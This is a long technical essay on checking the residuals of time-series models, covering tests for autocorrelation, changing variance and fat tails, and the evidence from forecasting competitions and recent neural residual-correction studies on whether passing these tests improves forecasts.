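A fault in one part of a model can make the test of another part fail. Changing variance creates false signs of autocorrelation and fat tails, and a wrong model of the mean creates false signs of changing variance. An analyst who runs every test at once and fixes whatever fails may therefore fix the wrong part. It is safer to plot the data and residuals first, then check the mean, the variance and the distribution of the standardised residuals, and finally recheck the mean with a test that allows for changing variance.

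### Changing variance can look like autocorrelation

The Ljung-Box test assumes that each sample autocorrelation of pure noise has a variance of about 1/T. That is correct for independent innovations. For GARCH innovations, which are uncorrelated but not independent, the variance at lag k in a long series is

(1 + γₖ/σ⁴)/T

where σ² is the long-run variance and γₖ is the autocovariance of the squared innovations at lag k. Large shocks tend to follow large shocks, so γₖ is positive and the autocorrelations vary more than the test allows.

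In the earlier GARCH(1,1) example with α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, γ₁ is 0.50 and σ² is 1, so the lag-1 autocorrelation has 1.5 times the usual variance. A 5% check at that lag therefore gives a false alarm about 11% of the time, the same rate as for the AR(1) coefficient. Testing more lags together raises the rate further, because γₖ shrinks by only 5% per lag. Over ten lags, the statistic averages 14 instead of 10, and the false-alarm rate is about 22%.

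Francis Diebold's 1986 correction multiplies each squared autocorrelation by σ⁴/(σ⁴ + γₖ). In the example, this factor is 0.67 at lag 1, which brings the average of that term back to 1. Silvapulle and Evans (1996), in *Testing for Serial Correlation in the Presence of Dynamic Heteroscedasticity*, applied the correction to regression residuals and found that the false-alarm rates were still inaccurate. Diebold had tested it under easier conditions, on a directly observed series with an ARCH process of known order. Some of Silvapulle and Evans's processes also had such heavy tails that the squares have no finite variance, so γₖ does not exist.

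A robust test that Jeffrey Wooldridge published in 1991 did much better in the same simulations. The analyst

1. regresses the squared residuals on their own lags to estimate the variance at each moment, then divides the residuals and the model's predictors by the standard deviation;
2. regresses each lagged residual on the predictors and keeps the part they don't explain;
3. multiplies today's residual by each of these unexplained parts, and regresses a column of ones on the products;
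4. compares T minus the sum of squared residuals from that last regression with a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom, where K is the number of lagged residuals.

Without autocorrelation, the products average zero. The test compares their average with their variability, so it remains valid even if the variance estimates in step 1 are wrong. Its false-alarm rate usually stayed below the nominal 5%. The ordinary tests over five lags reached up to 70% in long series, though only for ARCH processes at the limit of stability.

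Francq, Roy and Zakoïan (2005), in *Diagnostic checking in ARMA models with uncorrelated errors*, keep the Ljung-Box statistic but compare it with a different distribution. They derive the covariance matrix of the residual autocorrelations for innovations that are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, including the effect of estimating the coefficients. The statistic behaves like a weighted sum of chi-square variables, whose weights are the eigenvalues of this matrix. The analyst estimates the matrix from the data and uses software to calculate the p-value numerically. This version also works with one or two lags for an ARMA(1,1), where the ordinary test has no degrees of freedom left.

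Estimating the matrix requires technical choices that can affect the result. Boubacar Maïnassara and Saussereau (2024), in *Diagnostic checking in multivariate ARMA models with dependent errors*, avoid these choices with a self-normalised test. It scales the autocorrelations by a quantity calculated from running totals of the same data, so that the unknown variances cancel, and uses tabulated critical values. They compared the tests on 1,000 simulated series from an ARMA(1,1) with φ = 0.95 and θ = −0.6, fitting the correct model each time. The table gives the false-alarm rates at a nominal 5% with 12 lags.

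| Observations | Ordinary Ljung-Box, independent innovations | Ordinary Ljung-Box, GARCH innovations | Francq-Roy-Zakoïan, GARCH | Self-normalised, GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.6% | 17.1% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| 2,000 | 5.9% | 19.9% | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 22.5% | 3.7% | 6.9% |

Self-normalisation reduces the test's power in shorter series. With 500 observations, independent innovations and three lags, the self-normalised test detected a missing autoregressive term 65% of the time, compared with 86% for the ordinary test, when both were adjusted to the same false-alarm rate. With 2,000 observations, the difference was small.

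Boubacar Maïnassara and Saussereau also tested 5,154 daily returns on the CAC 40 index of French shares, from 1990 to 2010. The ordinary tests rejected white noise at the 1% level, but the self-normalised ones did not. An analyst who relied on the ordinary tests would have added lags to a model of the mean that needed none. The squared returns followed an ARMA(1,1) with coefficients of 0.979 and −0.891. For a GARCH(1,1), those coefficients are α + β and −β, so α = 0.09 and β = 0.89, close to the example above.

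*Distribution of residual autocorrelations for multiplicative seasonal ARMA models* (2019) provides robust tests for seasonal models too. In *Diagnostic checking of periodic vector autoregressive time series models with dependent errors*, Boubacar Maïnassara and Ursu (2024) cover multi-series models whose coefficients vary with the season. They found that the ordinary tests can reject far too often or far too rarely. The tests can reject too rarely when calm tends to follow large shocks, because γₖ is then negative.

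### A wrong mean can look like changing variance

The ARCH-LM test assumes the model of the mean is right. Lumsdaine and Ng (1998), in *Testing for ARCH in the Presence of a Possibly Misspecified Conditional Mean*, show that omitted variables, structural change and unstable parameters make the test reject constant variance too often. Each residual is the innovation plus the model's mistake about the mean. If the recent past helps predict the size of that mistake, it also helps predict the squared residual.

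Suppose a series has independent normal innovations with variance 1, and its mean is 0 for the first 80% of the sample and 2 after that. An analyst who fits a single constant gets 0.4. The squared residuals then average 1.16 before the shift and 3.56 after it, so their autocorrelation is about 0.17 at every short lag. This is close to the lag-1 value of 0.18 for the GARCH process above, even though the innovation variance is constant here. A plot of the series would clearly show the shift in the mean.

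A missing linear lag does much less harm. In the earlier example of an AR(1) fitted to AR(2) data, the first two residual autocorrelations were −0.125 and 0.1375. If the innovations are normal, the autocorrelations of the squared residuals are the squares of these numbers, 0.016 and 0.019. An ARCH-LM test would need thousands of observations to detect them.

Nonlinearity is more dangerous. In *Testing for ARCH in the presence of nonlinearity of unknown form*, Blake and Kapetanios (2005) simulated constant-variance series from several nonlinear processes, fitted an AR(1), and applied the ARCH-LM test at the 5% level. In the threshold processes, the coefficient on the previous value depends on whether that value was negative. In the bilinear process, the current value depends on the product of the previous value and the previous innovation. The table shows the false-alarm rates with 200 observations.

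| True process | Ordinary test | With recursive residual | With neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), coefficient 0.5 | 4.7% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Threshold, 0.1 below zero and 0.5 above | 5.5% | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| Threshold, −0.3 and 0.9 | 25.8% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Threshold, −0.8 and 0.9 | 48.7% | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Bilinear, coefficient 0.3 | 77.7% | 17.3% | 6.6% |

The third column uses Lumsdaine and Ng's remedy, which adds the previous period's recursive residual to the model of the mean. A recursive residual is the error in predicting an observation from a model fitted only to earlier data. Blake and Kapetanios's own remedy is to add a small neural network, which can approximate a nonlinear mean of unknown form, to the AR(1) and then test the new residuals for ARCH effects.

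The network also removes some real evidence of changing variance. The detection rate fell from 96% to 87% for an ARCH process with a coefficient of 0.5, and from 26% to 18% for one with a coefficient of 0.1.

Blake and Kapetanios studied 39 quarterly real exchange rates against the yen. The ordinary test found ARCH effects in 18 of them, but the new tests found them in only about a quarter of the series, and the paper concludes that many of the original findings were spurious. Some probably were, but each series had fewer than 170 observations, and the new tests may have missed weak ARCH effects because they have less power.

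### Changing variance can look like fat tails

The GARCH process above has normal innovations, but the series it generates has a kurtosis of 3.8 instead of 3. The series mixes draws from narrow normal distributions on calm days with draws from wide ones on turbulent days, which produces more extreme values than a single normal distribution with the same variance. At that kurtosis, 240 residuals are enough for a Jarque-Bera test to reject normality, and 1,000 give a statistic of 25, although the standardised residuals of the correct model would pass.

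An analyst who tests the raw residuals for normality first may respond to a failure by fitting a Student-t distribution with constant variance. A kurtosis of 3.8 implies about 12 degrees of freedom and a 95% interval of ±1.99 every day, barely wider than the normal distribution's ±1.96. The interval is most wrong on the day after a shock of 4, when it should be ±3.10.

### The order of the checks

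1. **Plot the series and the residuals.** Look for shifts in level, swings that grow with the level, and outliers. A single recording error can hide autocorrelation. Among 100 residuals with variance 1, one value of 10 roughly doubles the sum of squares, so a true autocorrelation of 0.3 will appear as about 0.15, inside the usual band.
2. **Check the mean.** Apply a Ljung-Box or Breusch-Godfrey test to the residuals. Changing variance usually causes false alarms here, so treat a narrow failure as provisional.
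3. **Check the variance.** Apply an ARCH-LM or McLeod-Li test to the same residuals. If it fails, fit a GARCH equation and test the squared standardised residuals.
4. **Check the distribution.** Draw a Q-Q plot of the standardised residuals and, if extreme quantiles matter, examine the tails closely.
5. **Check the mean again.** Apply a Ljung-Box test to the standardised residuals, which have constant variance if the GARCH equation is right. If there is no GARCH equation, use a robust test on the ordinary residuals.

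The mean is checked before the variance partly because errors in the mean tend to matter more. According to Estima, leftover autocorrelation is generally much more serious than changing variance, since many models exist mainly to describe how a series evolves. Vansteenberghe uses the same order, taking an ARIMA model through the Box-Jenkins steps before testing for ARCH effects.

In the last step, as in the test on squares, some programs subtract the number of fitted coefficients from the degrees of freedom and others do not, as Miklovic and colleagues discussed. When the result is close to the significance threshold, the analyst should check which the program does.

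After any repair, the analyst should refit the model and return to the check of the mean, because a new term changes every residual.

### Three tests, many models

If a model is correct and an analyst runs three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Running each test at 1.7% brings that chance back to about 5%, but makes each test less likely to detect a real flaw. The stricter level makes most sense when the analyst plans to reject a model for any single failure. If a failure only prompts a closer look, 5% is reasonable.

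*Bootstrapping a Powerful Mixed Portmanteau Test for Time Series* (2020) proposes a joint test of the residuals and their squares. The test also uses the correlations between the residuals and the squares, which can reveal that falls increase later variance more than rises do. A joint test controls the overall rate of false alarms, but after a rejection the analyst still needs separate tests to find the fault.

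Trying models until one passes makes it more likely that a bad model will pass. If five inadequate models each have an 80% chance of failing a test, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Models of the same series tend to fail together, so the actual chance is lower, but the p-value of the model that passes is still too favourable. Each added lag also fits some noise, which removes chance autocorrelation from the residuals without improving forecasts.

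An analyst can limit this by fixing the tests, lags and significance levels in advance and recording how many models they tried. With enough data, they can also hold back the last part of the series from the model search and test the chosen model's one-step errors on it.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

| What the analyst finds | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Residual autocorrelation at lag 1 or 2 | Another autoregressive or moving-average term |
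| Residual autocorrelation at lag 12 in monthly data | A seasonal term |
| Autocorrelations of the series that hardly fade | Differencing |
| Swings that grow with the level | A log transformation |
| A lasting jump in level | A dummy variable equal to 0 before the break and 1 after it |
| Calm and turbulent periods at any level | A GARCH equation |
| Standardised residuals with fat tails | Student-t innovations |

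Analysts can easily difference a series too often. Differencing white noise produces a series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5, so a large negative spike at lag 1 after differencing suggests that the analyst should undo the differencing. Meisenbacher, Turowski and colleagues (2022), in *Review of Automated Time Series Forecasting Pipelines*, describe an automated method that looks for a slow decline in the autocorrelations, defined as a rate below 10%, as evidence of a trend. The autocorrelations of an AR(1) with φ = 0.95 decline by only 5% per lag, so such a rule could lead to differencing the series even though it always returns to its mean. Meisenbacher and colleagues recommend a single formal test for each kind of non-stationarity, because several tests can give conflicting answers.

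Logs and GARCH equations both deal with changing variance, but they address different causes. If sales swing by 10%, the swings are 10 units when sales are 100 and 100 units when sales are 1,000. After taking logs, both are about 0.1. A GARCH equation would model the larger swings as the result of recent shocks, when their cause is the higher level of sales. Since a transformation changes the whole model, it should come before the choice of lags.

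A break dummy is most convincing when the analyst knows the date from another source, such as a change in the law. If the analyst instead tries every date in the middle 70% of the sample and keeps the best, the dummy needs a t-statistic of about 3, rather than 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level.

### A choice among three candidates

The figures in this table are invented. The three candidates model a commodity's weekly price change, using 500 weeks for fitting and 60 for the holdout. The tests for model C use standardised residuals.

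| Invented candidate | Holdout RMSE | Ljung-Box p-value | ARCH-LM p-value | Jarque-Bera p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AR(1), constant variance | 2.00 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| B: AR(2), constant variance | 2.02 | 0.03 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| C: AR(2) with GARCH(1,1) | 2.03 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

Model A has the lowest RMSE, but its mean squared error is only 3% lower than C's. In the earlier comparison of an AR(1) with an AR(2), the standard error of such a difference over 60 points was about 5%, and changing variance would make it larger. The holdout therefore gives almost no reason to prefer A.

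The ARCH-LM results are strong evidence that the residual variance of A and B changes over time, which casts doubt on the other tests of those two models. B's Ljung-Box p-value of 0.03 could easily be a false alarm. C has the same form of mean equation and passes once the GARCH equation accounts for the changing variance, which supports that explanation. A's p-value of 0.002 is harder to dismiss, so the analyst runs Wooldridge's robust test on both A and B. Suppose the p-values are 0.01 for A and 0.28 for B. The analyst then concludes that the model needs the second lag and rejects A.

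The Jarque-Bera results for A and B are weak evidence about the shape of the innovations, because changing variance alone could explain them. C's p-value of 0.02 is relevant to that shape. C fails the test at the 5% level but passes at the stricter 1.7% level, so the analyst looks at the Q-Q plot and considers how the forecasts will be used.

C is the best choice for a trading firm that needs weekly intervals, since B's intervals would have the same width in calm and turbulent weeks. If the firm also needs a 1-in-1,000 limit, it should refit C with Student-t innovations and check the tails again. A buyer who wants only the expected price change could use B, which is easier to maintain and gives nearly the same point forecasts as C.

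### When no model passes

If every reasonable candidate fails a test, the forecaster can still use the best of them, but should not rely on the usual formula for its prediction intervals. Bootstrap and conformal methods set the width of an interval from the model's past errors instead of from a normal distribution.

To bootstrap an interval, the forecaster simulates a future from the model's equation, using a randomly drawn past residual as the innovation in each period. Repeating this several thousand times gives a collection of possible futures, and the middle 95% of the values in each period form the interval. The residuals can have any distribution, but drawing them at random assumes they are independent. In the earlier example of a shop with autocorrelated weekly demand, a bootstrap from the constant-mean model would still give the four-week total a variance of 4 instead of 6.2.

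Drawing blocks of consecutive residuals preserves some of the autocorrelation, but the blocks come from calm and turbulent periods alike, so the interval does not reflect today's volatility. To correct this, the forecaster can draw standardised residuals and run them through a GARCH equation that starts from today's variance. No draw can be more extreme than the largest past residual, so 200 residuals are too few to estimate a 1-in-1,000 limit one step ahead.

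Conformal prediction uses errors on data that the forecaster did not use to fit the model. Suppose there are 99 such errors. The forecaster ranks them by absolute size and takes the 95th smallest, and the 95% interval is the next forecast plus or minus that amount. If the 99 errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next error has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. Its chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest is then at least 95%, however bad the model is, though a poor model gets wide intervals. With only 24 errors, the forecaster must use the largest, and with fewer than 19, no finite 95% interval has this guarantee. The errors must also come from data that was not used to choose the model, since the chosen model's errors on that data tend to be too small.

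Time series are generally not exchangeable, but Roberto Oliveira and colleagues proved in 2024 that the method loses little coverage if the series is stationary and its dependence fades quickly enough. This is average coverage, however, and for the GARCH series above, the conformal interval would be close to ±1.96 every day, which is too narrow after a large shock. Dividing each error by a forecast of its standard deviation before ranking the errors can correct much of this, but it requires a reasonable model of the variance. The shop could apply the method directly to the errors in its four-week totals, which already reflect autocorrelation, but it would need several years of data to have enough of these errors.

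An adaptive version, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, drops the assumption of exchangeability. After each outcome, the forecaster updates the miss rate that the next interval allows:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + g(0.05 − missₜ)

where aₜ is the allowed miss rate, missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and g is the size of the adjustment. A miss widens the next interval, and a hit narrows it slightly. Starting from 0.05 with g = 0.05, the actual miss rate over 1,000 forecasts must lie between 3% and 7%, whatever the series does. The price is erratic intervals. One miss reduces the allowed rate to 0.0025, and a second in a row makes it negative, so the next interval is infinitely wide. Over 24 monthly forecasts, the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

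### Automated pipelines rarely check residuals

Many organisations forecast too many series for an analyst to inspect each one, so a program has to choose the models. Meisenbacher and colleagues reviewed 63 papers on automating this work. They describe three whose programs test residuals for autocorrelation, one with a Box-Pierce test and two with Ljung-Box, and their table of methods marks a fourth as having a checking step. All four are among the 41 papers that use statistical models, and the other 22 use only machine learning. The review also includes the search procedure behind auto.arima, which selects a model by AIC without testing the residuals.

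These counts cover published methods, not the software that companies use. Meisenbacher and colleagues recommend adding residual analysis to machine-learning pipelines as well. But a program that responded to every Ljung-Box failure by adding lags would cause new problems. On data like the GARCH example, with ten lags, it would add lags to a correct model of the mean about one time in five. It would need a robust test and a limit on how many models it can fit.

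## Do models that pass the tests forecast better?

Residual tests are a poor guide to which of several models will give the best point forecasts. In large trials, simple methods matched ARIMA models that analysts had carefully chosen and checked. Just after a sudden change, a model that fails the tests can even beat the correct one. But autocorrelated residuals are forecastable, so if the autocorrelation is real and not due to chance, the model could be improved. The improvement may be tiny, and no test on past data can establish whether the same patterns will continue.

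### The textbook's advice

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos write in the textbook section *Seasonal ARIMA models* that forecasters would normally use the best model they could find, even if it did not pass every test. For the corticosteroid sales, their hand-picked model failed the Ljung-Box test, and so did the model auto.arima chose with its default settings. They still use a failing model for its point forecasts, but warn that its prediction intervals may be inaccurate.

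Residuals can help in building a model. For the European retail index, spikes in the residual autocorrelations at lags 2 and 3 led to adding moving-average terms, and AICc fell from 74.36 with two such terms to 68.53 with three. But auto.arima chose the same three-term model without testing residuals. A missing term that leaves a large residual autocorrelation also worsens the fit, so selecting a model by an information criterion will often add the term too.

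### Forecasting competitions

In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon presented a comparison of forecasting methods on 111 real series to the Royal Statistical Society. Simple methods such as exponential smoothing did at least as well as ARMA models chosen by the Box-Jenkins method. Many of the statisticians present did not accept this result. Maurice Priestley replied that a method's performance depends on the model the series follows and on the analyst's ability to identify and fit it. Others suspected that Makridakis and Hibon were not very good at Box-Jenkins modelling.

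Makridakis answered with an open competition, published in 1982, in which experts ran their preferred methods on 1,001 series. The Box-Jenkins method took more than an hour per series, so its expert applied it to only 111 of them. The table shows the average absolute percentage error on those 111. The exponential smoothing in the table is the simplest kind, applied after removing the seasonal pattern.

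| Steps ahead | Exponential smoothing | Box-Jenkins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 11.4% |
| Average of 1 to 18 | 16.8% | 18.0% |

Simple exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average of past values, whose weights shrink geometrically with age. An ARIMA(0,1,1) model gives the same forecasts. Analysts using the Box-Jenkins method could have chosen that model, so when their forecasts were less accurate than simple exponential smoothing, it was because they chose a different one.

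In *ARMA Models and the Box-Jenkins Methodology* (1997), Makridakis and Hibon investigated why Box-Jenkins models tended to forecast less accurately than simpler methods. They blamed differencing, which determines how a model extends the trend. When they removed and extrapolated the trend in other ways, ARMA models forecast more accurately. Using an AR(1), an AR(2) or an ARMA(1,1) for every series could also give more accurate forecasts than the full Box-Jenkins procedure.

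Residual checks are poor at detecting a wrong trend. Suppose a series is a random walk with monthly innovations of variance 1, and the analyst wrongly includes a drift of 0.1 a month. One step ahead, the mistake adds 0.01 to a mean squared error of 1, or 1%. Eighteen steps ahead, it adds (18 × 0.1)² = 3.24 to a mean squared error of 18, or 18%. The false drift lowers every residual by 0.1, which leaves their autocorrelations unchanged, and with 100 months of data, a shift of 0.1 in the mean is only one standard error.

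Later competitions were larger. The M3 competition of 2000 had 3,003 series, and the Theta method won with an average symmetric percentage error of 13.0%, against 13.6% for exponential smoothing with a damped trend and 14.0% for an automatic Box-Jenkins program. Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah later showed that the Theta method is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with drift. In the M4 competition of 2018, which had 100,000 series, automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing performed almost equally well. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network beat both, and most of the leading entries combined several methods. In the M5 competition of 2020, which used Walmart sales data, the leading entries relied on decision trees trained on many series at once and beat the best exponential smoothing benchmark by more than 20%.

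None of these competitions grouped its entries by whether their residuals passed a test. The competitions are good evidence that the Box-Jenkins cycle as a whole does not guarantee better forecasts, but much weaker evidence about its checking stage, because a poor choice of differencing could have cancelled any gain from the checks.

### After a break, a wrong model can win

David Hendry and colleagues at Oxford have a different objection. Residual tests ask whether a model describes the past, and economies change.

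If a series consists of independent values with mean 0 and variance 1, the correct model always forecasts 0 and has a mean squared error of 1. A random-walk forecast, which repeats the last value, has a mean squared error of 2. Its residuals have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5, so with 100 observations it fails a Ljung-Box test by a wide margin.

If the mean jumps to 3 in the latest period, the old model still forecasts 0, and its mean squared error for the next period is 1 + 3² = 10. The random-walk forecast has already moved to the new level, so its error is still 2. If the jump comes one period later, after the last observation, neither forecast reflects it, and the random walk is again slightly worse, at 11 against 10.

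Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, find the same pattern in a richer setting. They simulate a variable that depends on several predictors, let the predictors' means or dynamics shift, and compare ways of forecasting the variable. The table shows mean squared errors relative to those of a plain AR(1) for the variable, from the middle of three versions of the simulation. The break rows are averages over five kinds of break that affect all the predictors.

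| Time of forecast | Regression, with AR(1) forecasts of the predictors | Regression, with the predictors' last values | Last value of the variable itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| Just after a break | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| A little later | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Later still | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Repeating last values is deliberately crude, but some version of it is best in both rows that closely follow a break. By the last row, the regression with AR(1) forecasts is more accurate again.

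The paper's rule for choosing predictors is to keep a variable if its noncentrality, the t-statistic its coefficient would have on average, is above 1. Including the variable lowers the mean squared error by roughly its squared noncentrality divided by T, while estimating its coefficient adds about 1/T. In the earlier AR(2) example, the second lag's expected t-statistic reaches 1 at 24 observations, where the AR(1) and AR(2) forecast equally well. A test at the 5% level would keep a variable at this threshold only 16% of the time, and a test at the 16% level, which is about as strict as AIC, would keep it 34% of the time. Castle and colleagues find that the rule still holds when there are breaks, and conclude that forecasters should select variables at looser significance levels than usual.

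Looser selection can keep irrelevant variables, which do little harm until their means shift. A small, mistaken coefficient then multiplies a large number. Just after a break confined to irrelevant predictors, the regression with AR(1) forecasts had about two and a half times the mean squared error of the plain AR(1).

This work gives forecasters reason to distrust any model just after a structural break, even one that passed its tests the month before. It is a weaker argument against the tests themselves, because Kilian and Inoue show that holdout rankings, the main alternative, can also fail under structural change.

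### What a failed test is worth

The argument for the tests is that they can reveal predictable errors. If today's residual is correlated with tomorrow's, a forecaster can predict part of tomorrow's error and correct for it. By the rule given earlier, correcting for a single autocorrelation of r lowers the mean squared error by a fraction of about r².

*Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Cini, Marisca and colleagues, 2023) makes the same case for neural networks. Holdout error shows which model is best but not whether that model is any good, because the lowest possible error is unknown for real data. Correlated residuals show that a better forecast is possible, although the paper notes that the tests do not measure how much better it would be.

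They check this on simulated data, where they know the optimum. The data contain many series, each of which depends on its own past and on the past of its neighbours in a network. Their test counts how often two residuals have the same sign. It compares each residual with the next one in the same series, with those of neighbouring series at the same moment, or with both. For an adequate model, each of these statistics is roughly standard normal, so values beyond ±1.96 are failures at the 5% level. The table shows results for three of their models on data in which every series has its own dynamics.

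| Model | Mean absolute error above the optimum | Time statistic | Neighbour statistic | Combined statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores neighbours | 70% | 10.8 | −10.1 | 0.5 |
| Uses neighbours | 10% | 10.5 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| Uses neighbours and adapts to each series | 0.4% | 1.8 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

The worst model passes the combined test because a large positive correlation over time cancels a large negative one between neighbours. The second model fails that test, although its forecasts are far better, so an analyst who relied on the combined test would pick the worse of the two. The separate statistics correctly reject both. Only the third model passes all three tests, and it is almost optimal.

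The size of a failing test statistic is also a poor measure of forecast accuracy. When all the series shared the same dynamics, one model's error was 25% above the optimum with a combined statistic of 36, while another's was 37% above with a statistic of 252.

### Training a second model on the residuals

Several studies from 2026 test the argument directly, by training a second neural network to predict the errors of the first.

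*One Step Closer to Ground Truth* (Biswas, Elahi and colleagues, 2026) uses eight standard datasets, four on electricity transformers and one each on electricity use, road traffic, weather and exchange rates. The main network is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reads 96 time steps and forecasts up to 720. A second Transformer learns to predict the main network's errors, and the final forecast is the main network's forecast minus 0.05 times the predicted error. The residuals failed a Ljung-Box test for autocorrelation on all eight datasets, with p-values below one in a million.

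As a control, the study also trained the second network on the same residuals in shuffled order. The table gives mean squared errors for forecasts of the next 96 steps on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | First network alone | With correction | Correction trained on shuffled residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (ETTh1) | 0.386 | 0.367 | 0.397 |
| Electricity use | 0.148 | 0.017 | 0.223 |
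| Weather | 0.174 | 0.026 | 0.254 |
| Exchange rates | 0.086 | 0.004 | 0.124 |

Most of these gains are too large for the method to have produced. With a weight of 0.05, even a perfect prediction of every error would shrink each error by only 5% and lower the mean squared error by 9.75%. The reported reductions for electricity use, weather and exchange rates are between 85% and 95%.

The study's results for other weights confirm the problem. When a forecaster subtracts a fixed prediction multiplied by a weight, the mean squared error is a quadratic function of the weight. For electricity use, the reported errors are 0.148 at a weight of 0, 0.062 at 0.7 and 0.114 at 1. The quadratic through these points gives 0.132 at a weight of 0.05, not the reported 0.017, and it never falls below 0.056.

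The control result is also implausible, because a correction with so small a weight could hardly raise the error from 0.148 to 0.223. The most likely explanation is that the study scaled or scored the corrected forecasts differently from the uncorrected ones. The 5% reduction on the transformer data is arithmetically possible, but only if the second network predicted half the variance of the errors.

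The Ljung-Box failures are also weak evidence, because Biswas and colleagues calculate each residual from an average of overlapping forecasts made many steps ahead. Such errors are autocorrelated even when a model is perfect.

*TEFL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the overlap. To forecast the next 96 steps, it uses the errors of the forecast the network made 96 steps ago, which are all known by now. A small added module turns those errors into a correction. If the network had used all the information in the past, those errors would not help, because they depend only on innovations that had already arrived when it made the new forecast.

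The correction lowered the average mean squared error on all ten datasets, across five types of network. The reductions ranged from 3.4% for the euro-dollar exchange rate to 18.1% for one set of measurements of water loss from plants. When the researchers added artificial drift to three of the datasets, the reductions grew from 6–9% to 16–26%. However, those runs left out a common step that rescales each input to its own recent level, and that step might have dealt with much of the drift on its own.

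Part of the gain could come from using older data, since the errors of the previous forecast depend on data up to 192 steps old. Huang and colleagues tested this on three datasets by giving the ordinary networks 192 steps of input. In most cases these networks still did worse than the corrected networks with 96 steps.

Their training also reverses the usual aim of residual analysis. In the first phase, they penalise the main network if its errors look like white noise, so that the module has a pattern to learn. That network's residuals should therefore fail a Ljung-Box test, and only the errors of the corrected forecast indicate how good the combined model is.

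### When the second model makes things worse

Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* a case where the same idea failed. They forecast the volatility of three American index funds and two shares, using about 4,600 hourly observations of each from 2020 to 2023. The target is the logarithm of the sum of the last six squared hourly returns. Their first model is a regression on the target's latest value and its averages over three and six hours. The second is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, trained only on the regression's residuals.

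The regression removed about 82% of the variance and left almost no autocorrelation at lag 1, but adding the LSTM raised the average mean squared error from 0.3049 to 0.3594. The error rose for all five assets, and each increase was significant under a Diebold-Mariano test. An LSTM trained on the original series had the lowest average error, 0.2649. Lian and colleagues conclude that a model can forecast well and leave simpler residuals that are still no easier for a second model to predict.

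The regression's residuals were not white noise, though. Their autocorrelation at lag 6 averaged −0.37. The researchers do not commit to a cause, but it may be that the target is a six-hour sum. A large return enters the sum unexpectedly and drops out exactly six hours later, and a regression on averages cannot fully anticipate that drop. By the r² rule, adding a single linear term in the error from six hours earlier would lower the mean squared error by about 14%, to 0.26, which is as good as the LSTM trained on the original series.

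So the leftover pattern was forecastable, but the LSTM didn't capture it. The settings search tried input windows of 5, 10 and 20 hours and chose 5, which excludes lag 6. The LSTM was also trained on the regression's in-sample residuals but then had to correct out-of-sample forecast errors. When there is little signal, a flexible model can easily add more noise than it removes. A Ljung-Box test or an autocorrelation plot would have pointed to lag 6, which one added coefficient could have corrected.

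### Does an ideal forecaster leave correlated errors?

In *TEFL*, Huang and colleagues also argue from theory that even an "oracle", which knows how the data arise, leaves autocorrelated one-step errors when measurements are noisy and the underlying process is nonlinear. If this is true in general, it would undermine residual diagnostics, because a model could fail the Ljung-Box test and still be impossible to improve.

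The claim depends on which past values the oracle uses. The proof defines the oracle as the best forecast of yₜ given yₜ₋₁ alone. The best forecast from the whole observed past cannot have correlated errors. Given that past, its next error averages zero and its previous error is already known, so the product of the two also averages zero. The argument needs no assumption about linearity or noise.

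The difference appears even in a linear example. Suppose a hidden quantity follows an AR(1) with φ = 0.8 and variance 1, and each measurement adds independent noise of variance 0.5. The measurements have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8/1.5 = 0.533, so the best forecast from one measurement is 0.533 times the last value. This forecast has a mean squared error of 1.073, and its errors have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.11. The best forecast from all past measurements averages out some of the noise, which lowers the mean squared error to 1.024 and leaves the errors uncorrelated. An ARMA(1,1) with the right coefficients gives this forecast, and an analyst who saw the correlated residuals of the AR(1) would have good reason to try one.

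The theorem is correct for the predictor it defines, and it supports the usual view that a failed test means the forecaster has not used all the information in the past. It does little to explain the gains in the experiments, where the networks were given 96 past values. In the linear example, the best forecast gives each measurement 39% of the weight it gives the one after it, so using only the last 96 would lose almost nothing. The networks were more likely missing longer patterns, slow drifts, or structure they had not learned in training.

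### Point forecasts, intervals and early warning

Much of the dispute comes from asking one set of tests to do three jobs.

For point forecasts, the tests are more useful for finding candidate models than for choosing between them. A forecaster can use a spike at lag 6 or lag 12 to decide which term to add, then use an information criterion or a long enough holdout to check whether the term improves the forecast despite the added estimation error. Forecasters who rejected every model that failed the tests would often give up a good forecast for a worse one.

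The case for residual tests is stronger for prediction intervals, because the usual interval formulas assume the properties that the tests check. A GARCH equation hardly changes a point forecast, even when it changes the interval a lot, so the competition results on percentage errors are not a reason to skip testing for ARCH effects. Passing the tests is still not enough to make intervals reliable, since Hyndman found that the coverage of nominal 95% intervals could fall well below 95%.

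To detect a change early, a forecaster has to check the errors that arrive after the model goes into use. In the earlier example, the mean of the series jumped from 0 to 3. If the forecaster repeats a Ljung-Box test over five lags when the sample contains 95 values from before the jump and five from after it, the statistic will average about 16, above the critical value of 11.07. By plotting each new error, the forecaster would usually have noticed a problem after one or two.

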